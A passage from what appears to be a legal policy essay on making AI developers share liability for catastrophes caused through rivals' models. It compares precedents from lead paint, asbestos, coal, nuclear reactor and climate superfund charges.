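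Congress may also limit what the states can do by preempting their laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but the idea has returned several times since. In March 2026 the White House proposed that states should not penalise developers when a third party uses their products unlawfully (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). If Congress enacted that principle broadly, a state probably could not charge developers for an attack on a water supply, because the attackers would be third parties. The effect on ordinary negligence claims is harder to predict, because the White House also wanted to leave states free to enforce general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud.

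*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, originally barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Compensation was not on that list, so a state law about who pays for a catastrophe might have survived. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the House bill's two sponsors, published an outline on 19 November that would keep stronger state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

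Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor. But a Republican president can still veto bills, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) concludes that divided government makes the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. A state could still pass a collective charge, but developers could not be sure that it would last.

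European law has gone further in helping individual claimants. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Makers are liable for defects even if they were careful. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the presumed fact is likely. But the claimant must still connect her injury to a particular company's product, so the directive does not divide an untraceable loss among the companies in an industry. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove that a developer's fault had affected what an AI system did.

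### Whether a vote answers the objection

Suppose attackers use one developer's model to harm the residents of a city, and a statute lets the residents sue each of five developers, including that one, for a fifth of their loss. The other four did not injure the residents, and legislation cannot change that. If the statute calls the payments damages for a wrong, Weinrib's objection applies to them as much as it did to market-share liability.

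A legislature can require developers to pay for a danger that their industry creates without claiming that they are repairing a wrong, much as it requires drivers to buy insurance before they have hit anyone. The corrective-justice objection then does not apply. Judges in a negligence case cannot avoid the objection as easily, because their authority to order payment depends on the claim that the defendant wronged the claimant.

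Renaming the charge is not enough to justify it. The statute that lets residents sue each developer for a fifth of the loss moves the same amounts between the same people as one that collects the money for a fund and pays the residents from it. The fund is a real improvement because it avoids a public judgment that four developers wronged people whom they did not injure. But the legislature still has to give a reason why those developers should pay and chip makers or taxpayers should not.

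A legislature could also try to create the wrong missing from charge 2 by requiring every developer to report evidence that a rival was about to release a dangerous model. A developer that hid such evidence would have failed the people at risk, and making it pay some of their losses would be much closer to corrective justice. But only developers that broke this duty would owe anything, whereas Friedman's proposal also charges careful developers.

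Ramakrishnan believes that justice between the two parties is central to the structure of tort law, but he mostly sets it aside when he discusses AI. One of his reasons is that preventing enormous harms, such as a biological catastrophe, may matter far more than fairness between two litigants. This reason outweighs the corrective-justice objection without refuting it, and it would justify a charge imposed by a court as much as one imposed by a legislature. It also applies only if the charge makes such harms less likely. If shared residual liability only compensated victims, its supporters would need another reason to override the objection.

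A levy can treat developers unfairly even if it is not meant to repair a wrong, and much depends on the threshold for paying. The AI Kill Switch Act covers a system only if it cost more than $100 million to train and, when an operator offers it to others, only if it earned that operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If a compensation fund used the same tests, a developer that gave its weights away and earned nothing from them would pay nothing, even though its model might be the hardest to trace after an attack. Anthropic's proposed rules would cover a large developer that either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A fund could avoid the gap by adopting the spending test, which would cover some developers that give their models away.

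A developer might also pay twice for the same risk. Suppose its model creates an expected loss of $50 million a year, and it can expect to pay $30 million of this in ordinary damages before its money runs out. A $50 million levy would bring its expected bill to $80 million, while a $20 million levy would cover only the part it could not pay after a disaster. Legislators could make this adjustment in advance, but a judge hearing one case would struggle to, because the other payments might depend on lawsuits nobody had yet brought.

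Statutes also give companies less chance to answer the case against them. A developer that is sued can dispute the evidence about its own model, while one that pays a levy may only have been able to lobby. This hardly matters if the levy depends on a quantity an auditor can check, such as computing power, but it matters much more if an official assigns each developer a risk score, because the score is a judgment about that developer. A fair statute would let the developer see the evidence behind its score and appeal to a court.

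## What happened when courts and legislatures made whole industries pay

If Gifford is right to direct his objection at judges, a charge on an industry should be more secure when a legislature imposes it. Paint makers, asbestos employers, coal companies, reactor operators and oil producers have all faced such charges from courts or legislatures, but the charges from legislatures have not consistently been more secure.

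### Lead paint in Wisconsin

Steven Thomas alleged that as a small child he swallowed lead from old paint in homes his family rented in Milwaukee. His landlords had compensated him for their neglect of the paint. He also sued the companies that had made the paint's poisonous pigment, white lead carbonate, but he could not tell which of them had made the pigment in those homes.

Wisconsin had allowed risk-contribution liability for DES since 1984. An appeal court saw no reason to extend it to a poisoned child who already had a remedy against the landlords, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court extended it in *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005). Justice Louis Butler, writing for the four-justice majority, reasoned that the landlords' neglect and the sale of a toxic pigment were separate wrongs. He also thought the makers could bear the cost better than the child. A maker could still escape liability by proving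 that it had not sold the pigment in the area or while the house was standing.

The dissenters, quoted in National Review, complained that a company could now be liable for a product it "may or may not have produced", perhaps over 100 years earlier. An industry representative told Coatings World (2005) that the majority had obscured the role of a landlord who had settled for $320,000.

Butler lost his seat in 2008. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2014) attributes this to the uproar over *Thomas*, although the same majority had struck down a cap on medical malpractice damages the day before that ruling. In 2011 the legislature limited the rule to cases much like the original DES case. Claimants could use it only if the products were chemically identical, they sued the makers of at least 80 per cent of what was sold in the state, and they could not seek compensation from anyone else. Thomas would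 have failed the last test because he could seek compensation from his landlords.

According to the Wisconsin Civil Justice Council, a business group, this law did not at first apply to pending cases, but legislators extended it to them in the 2013 budget. The State Bar of Wisconsin reproduces the legislators' declaration that *Thomas* had raised substantial questions about due process, equal protection and the right to a jury.

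In *Thomas*, the pigment makers argued that it violated due process to attach severe and unexpected consequences to sales they had made long before. The court postponed the question until after a trial, as Bexis (2014), a blogger who defends drug companies, complains. Judge Rudolph Randa of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin decided it in the companies' favour in *Gibson v. American Cyanamid Co.*, another child's claim over a Milwaukee house. He relied on *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), in which the US Supreme Court had stopped the government from charging a former coal company for retired miners' health care.

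The Seventh Circuit reversed the trial judge in *Gibson v. American Cyanamid Co* (2014). It held that *Eastern Enterprises* did not control a case with different facts, because the justices there had agreed on a result but not on a reason, and that the Constitution gives states wide freedom to develop their own common law. The court also refused to let the 2013 amendment wipe out Gibson's claim, because Wisconsin's constitution protected a claim that he already had. Legislators therefore could not cancel the liability that judges had created for old sales when a person had already sued. The Wisconsin Supreme Court split 3–3 on whether the amendment could end existing claims when the issue reached it in another case.

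Claimants gained little from these victories. Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin's "Risk-Contribution" Theory* (2021) reports around 170 lawsuits, three of which went to trial in 2019 as test cases. The three claimants won $6 million from three companies. In April 2021, sixteen years after *Thomas*, the Seventh Circuit threw out the award, cleared one company and ordered a new trial for the other two.

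### Asbestos in England

Mesothelioma is a fatal cancer that usually appears decades after a person breathes in asbestos. Many victims in England had worked for several careless employers, and doctors could not say whose asbestos had caused the disease. In 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed such a victim to recover damages from any employer that had wrongfully increased the risk. Most lawyers took this to mean that each employer owed damages for the whole loss. The judges later limited what each employer owed, and Parliament then removed the limit.

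In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), Mr Barker had worked with asbestos for two employers and later while self-employed. One of the employers, Graessers, was insolvent and had no identifiable insurer, so Corus, the other employer, could not recover a contribution from it. The House of Lords held by four to one that each employer owed only a share matching its contribution to the risk, according to CMS's *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims* (2006).

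Lord Hoffmann reasoned that an employer that might have done no harm was liable only because the courts had relaxed the rules of proof, and that limiting its payment to its share of the risk made this less harsh. Lord Rodger, dissenting, objected that victims would now bear the share of any employer that had gone out of business. If a widow's loss is £200,000, and a solvent employer created a quarter of the risk and a bankrupt one the rest, she receives £50,000 under *Barker*.

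Parliament restored full liability in July 2006, less than three months later, through section 3 of the Compensation Act. The widow can now collect £200,000 from the solvent employer, which may seek £150,000 from the insolvent company but is unlikely to recover it. The main argument for the change was that people with mesothelioma often die within a year or two of diagnosis and should not have to spend that time tracing every employer and insurer from decades before. Parliament applied the change to past exposures but limited it to mesothelioma.

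Its effect became clearer in 2011, in a UK Supreme Court judgment in which Lord Phillips recounted this history. Asbestos dust from a factory had raised an office worker's risk of mesothelioma 18 per cent above the risk from the general air. The chance that the factory's asbestos caused her illness was therefore about 15 per cent (18/118), but her employer was still liable for all of her damages.

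Some victims had nobody to sue, because their employer had closed and no one could find its insurer. Parliament passed the Mesothelioma Act 2014 to compensate them through a levy on the companies that sell employers' liability insurance today, based on each company's current market share. A company that started selling such policies last year therefore helps compensate people for asbestos they breathed in the 1970s, when another insurer collected the premiums.

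### Coal companies and their former miners

American coal operators have to pay benefits to miners totally disabled by black lung disease. Congress created this duty in laws passed in 1969 and 1972, and it covered miners who had left the industry before those laws. A miner with the disease who had worked in the mines for ten years was presumed to have contracted it from that work, though an operator could try to rebut this. As Gifford pointed out, the last employer usually pays, even if the miner breathed most of the dust elsewhere.

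In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), coal operators told the US Supreme Court that when they employed miners who were later disabled, they could not have planned for the cost of compensating them. The Court upheld the charge, and Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that a law is not unconstitutional merely because it imposes a new liability for past acts and upsets settled expectations. He was reluctant to justify the charge by blame or deterrence, because the operators might not have known of the danger and no law can deter what has already happened. Instead, he reasoned that the miners' disabilities were a cost of producing coal, which Congress could rationally shift to the operators who had profited from the miners' labour and to coal buyers.

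In 1978 Congress added a tax on each ton of coal. The money goes into a fund that pays benefits when there is no responsible operator to charge. The tax has not always covered the benefits, and the fund has had to borrow from the Treasury.

The Coal Act of 1992 took the same approach to retired miners' health care, with a different result. The union's health funds were running short as companies left the industry and those that remained had to support other firms' retirees. Congress ordered companies that had signed agreements with the union to pay premiums for their former workers. Eastern Enterprises had transferred its mines to a subsidiary in 1965 and sold the subsidiary in 1987. The government charged it for more than 1,000 miners who had worked for it before 1966, which would probably cost the company $50 million to $100 million in total.

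Five justices ruled for Eastern in 1998, but they did not agree on why:

- Justice Sandra Day O'Connor and three others thought the charge was an unconstitutional taking of Eastern's property. It was severe, it reached far into the past, and it was out of proportion to Eastern's part in the problem. The union agreements that Eastern had signed did not promise lifetime care, and the ones that seemed to do so came after it had left.
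- Justice Anthony Kennedy thought the government had taken no particular property, because it had only ordered Eastern to pay money. He voted for Eastern because he thought so retroactive a charge violated due process.
- Justice Stephen Breyer and three other dissenters agreed with Kennedy that the question was one of due process, but thought the charge was fair. Eastern had benefited from the miners' work, had helped lead them to expect care, and had received its subsidiary's profits until 1987.

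Five justices therefore thought the charge unconstitutional, while a different five thought it was not a taking.

Kennedy gave the clearest explanation of why Eastern won when the black lung operators had lost. Black lung was a cost of the operators' own business that they had avoided paying. Eastern had employed the retirees, but in his view it was not responsible for their expectation of lifetime care or for the funds' shortfall. The dissenters disagreed about the expectation. On either view, past membership in the industry was not enough by itself to justify liability.

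### Reactor operators and one another's accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States. Since 1975 it has made every operator of a large commercial reactor contribute after a serious accident at any one of them. The scheme works in stages:

1. The operator must carry private insurance for each site, currently $500 million.
2. If the damage exceeds this, every operator pays the same maximum for each of its reactors, including the operator that had the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 adjustment for inflation set the maximum at about $158 million per reactor for each accident, plus up to 5 per cent for legal costs. An operator pays no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year.
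3. With some 95 reactors contributing, this provides about $16 billion in total, including the insurance. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to provide more.

An operator whose own reactor is safe could therefore owe $158 million because of someone else's carelessness. The best-known constitutional challenge, however, came from people who lived near planned power plants, not from the operators. They objected to the limit on total liability, then $560 million. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the US Supreme Court upheld the limit, partly because victims of a serious accident would have a secure fund and would not have to prove fault.

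The limit helps explain why the operators accepted the contributions. Without it, a single accident could have bankrupted any of them. They also knew the terms before an accident, could plan for the cost, and could avoid it by not running a reactor.

Nuclear utilities have never had to contribute under the scheme, so nobody knows how they would behave after a disaster. The plant's insurance covered the claims from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which came to about $71 million. A utility that has supported the scheme for decades might still go to court if it received a bill for 20 reactors.

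Friedman hopes that developers who share liability will watch one another, and reactor operators do. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts from across the industry to inspect members' plants. But at the time, an operator could owe at most $5 million per reactor for another operator's accident. A simpler explanation for the institute's founding is that operators feared a second accident would lead the government to close plants.

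### Oil companies and the cost of climate change

In 2024 Vermont and New York passed "climate superfund" laws, modelled on the federal law that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic waste sites. Both cover companies whose coal, oil and gas produced more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases. The money would pay for flood defences, stronger roads and other adaptations to a warmer climate.

Vermont bases its total on the treasurer's estimate of what the emissions have cost the state and its residents, while New York's legislature fixed its total in advance at $75 billion over 25 years. Insurance Journal's *Climate Cost Report Underway Even as Vermont's Climate Law Faces Lawsuits* (2025) explains that Vermont's estimate relies on models of how much more likely emissions made particular floods and heatwaves, and that the treasurer's report is due in January 2027.

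Each company then owes a share that matches its portion of the emissions. The Vermont General Assembly's *Liability of responsible parties* makes companies strictly liable and sets out the formula:

company's payment = cost to Vermont × (company's emissions / total emissions counted under the law)

If the cost were $2 billion, a company that accounted for 5 per cent of the emissions would owe $100 million. Vermont counts emissions from 1995 to 2024, and New York counts them from 2000 to 2024. Vermont officials can reduce a refiner's bill if they have already charged another company for extracting the same oil. A company may ask for reconsideration and then go to court. The law does not stop injured people from bringing their own lawsuits.

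Opponents argue that the companies did nothing wrong. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Marshall Helps Secure Major Win* (2026) points out that the companies had obeyed the law and that New York had used and profited from their fuel. The states that intervened against Vermont's law called it a "retroactive and extraterritorial shakedown", according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Moore*. Reason's *Lawsuit Challenges Vermont Climate Program* (2025) reports that opponents also object that the law charges producers and ignores the people around the world who burned the fuel.

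Supporters reply that somebody has to pay. Josh Elliott, who backs a similar bill in Connecticut, told Mother Jones that residents now pay for the damage through their property taxes, and that polluting companies should pay instead (*Judges keep striking down climate laws. Some states are fighting back*, 2026).

The states have a better case on causation than the DES daughters had, because greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere, so every large producer's fuel has contributed a little to the warming that Vermont is paying for. The customers who burned the fuel contributed too, which is a reason to charge them as well or to charge the producers less, but the producers still helped cause the harm.

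Two federal judges have ruled against New York's law without deciding whether it was fair. On 31 August 2026, Judge Brenda Sannes held that the federal Clean Air Act preempted it. She relied on a 2021 appeals court decision that had rejected New York City's climate lawsuit against oil companies. The state argued that a charge enacted by a legislature differed from a lawsuit for damages. She found "very little daylight" between them, according to Mondaq's *U.S. District Court Strikes New York Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026). On 23 September, Judge P. Kevin Castel reached the same conclusion and permanently barred New York from enforcing the law. Both judges also thought charging companies for foreign emissions would intrude on the federal government's control of foreign affairs.

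Neither judge decided whether the charge was unconstitutionally retroactive. New York filed notices of appeal on 23 October (Legal 500, *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions*, 2026). The outcome may depend on *Suncor v. Boulder County*, a case about local governments' climate lawsuits. The US Supreme Court heard that case in October and had not decided it by 20 November (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*, 2026). As of late November, the docket for the challenge to Vermont's law showed no ruling, so that law remained in force.

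### Why some charges survived

| Charge | Who imposed it | Had the payer done wrong? | Had it caused some of the harm? | Retroactive? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead pigment, Wisconsin | Court | Yes, if the claimant proved it | Possibly | Yes | Survived a federal due process challenge; legislature restricted it |
| Mesothelioma, England | Court, then Parliament | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Parliament replaced shares with full liability |
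| Levy on British insurers | Parliament | No | No | Yes, in effect | In force |
| Black lung benefits | Congress | Not necessarily | Presumed, if the miner had worked long enough | Yes | Upheld in 1976 |
| Retired miners' health care | Congress | No | Disputed | Yes | Struck down for Eastern in 1998 |
| Reactor contributions | Congress | Not necessarily | No, except the operator that had the accident | No | In force, but never collected |
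| Climate superfunds | State legislatures | Not necessarily | Yes, a small part | Yes | New York's struck down and under appeal; Vermont's awaiting a ruling |

The earlier arguments about institutions suggest that judges will favour the injured person in front of them and that legislators will be more protective of companies that lobby. Wisconsin fits this pattern, but in England the roles were reversed. Politics probably explains the difference better than the nature of either institution does. Wisconsin's business groups organised against *Thomas*, while Britain's dying workers had the support of unions and many members of Parliament.

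A legislature's vote did not protect a charge from the courts either. Wisconsin's judge-made rule survived a federal constitutional challenge nearly the same as the one that defeated the Coal Act's charge on Eastern. Enacting a charge openly did not help New York's legislature, because Judge Sannes treated the charge like the lawsuit it resembled. But her ruling was about federal and state power, so it does not show that an open charge is as hard to justify as damages for a wrong.

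When a charge was based on past conduct, the payer's connection with the loss mattered a great deal. The coal operators had employed the miners whose lungs the dust had damaged, and the English employers had all exposed the worker who sued. Eastern avoided paying because a majority thought its connection with the funds' shortage was too weak. None of these charges required proof to the ordinary standard that the payer had caused the loss. The courts and legislatures required some link, but a looser one than Weinrib would accept.

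Reactor operators have no such link to a rival's accident, which makes their scheme the closest precedent for charging an AI developer for a rival's disaster. They pay because they knew the terms beforehand and received a limit on their own liability in return. Friedman's proposal could give developers the same notice, but not the limit. If a legislature added one, careful developers would find the charge easier to accept, but at the victims' expense. If a catastrophe cost $50 billion and the fund stopped at $16 billion, someone else would have to pay the remaining $34 billion.

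The AI industry also has far fewer firms to share the bill. To raise $15 billion, five developers would have to pay $3 billion each, about what the owner of 19 reactors could owe. Most utilities can recover at least some of their costs from customers who have little choice but to buy electricity. A developer that raised prices after a rival's disaster could lose customers to a foreign competitor outside the scheme.

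Britain's levy on insurers is the other close match, because the companies that pay it need not have insured anyone who used asbestos. Its supporters could argue that the industry as a whole had collected premiums for the policies that nobody could find, but that is a weak reason to charge a new insurer, and AI developers have collected nothing comparable. The levy shows that a legislature can charge firms for other firms' liabilities without accusing them of wrongdoing, if the sums are predictable and the firms can pass them on.

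The full liability that English law imposes on employers is a better model for cases with several careless developers than for making a careful developer pay for a rival's carelessness. If two developers had both carelessly exposed a city to attack and one was bankrupt, making the other pay for everything would resemble section 3 of the Compensation Act. A rule like that would not cover a developer that had endangered nobody in the city, just as section 3 would not cover an employer that never used asbestos.

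Whether an American charge survived a legal challenge could depend on when Congress imposed it. If Congress waited for a catastrophe and then charged the responsible developer's rivals, they would have a stronger complaint than Eastern, which had at least employed the people it had to pay for, because they would have caused neither the victims' losses nor the failed developer's shortage of money. *Eastern Enterprises* might not protect them, since the justices in the majority never agreed on a reason, but Congress could avoid most of this problem by acting before a catastrophe. Even then, a charge based on past releases would be retroactive for a developer that had already published a model's weights, since it could not withdraw them. If the charge applied only to later releases, the developer could still change what it did.
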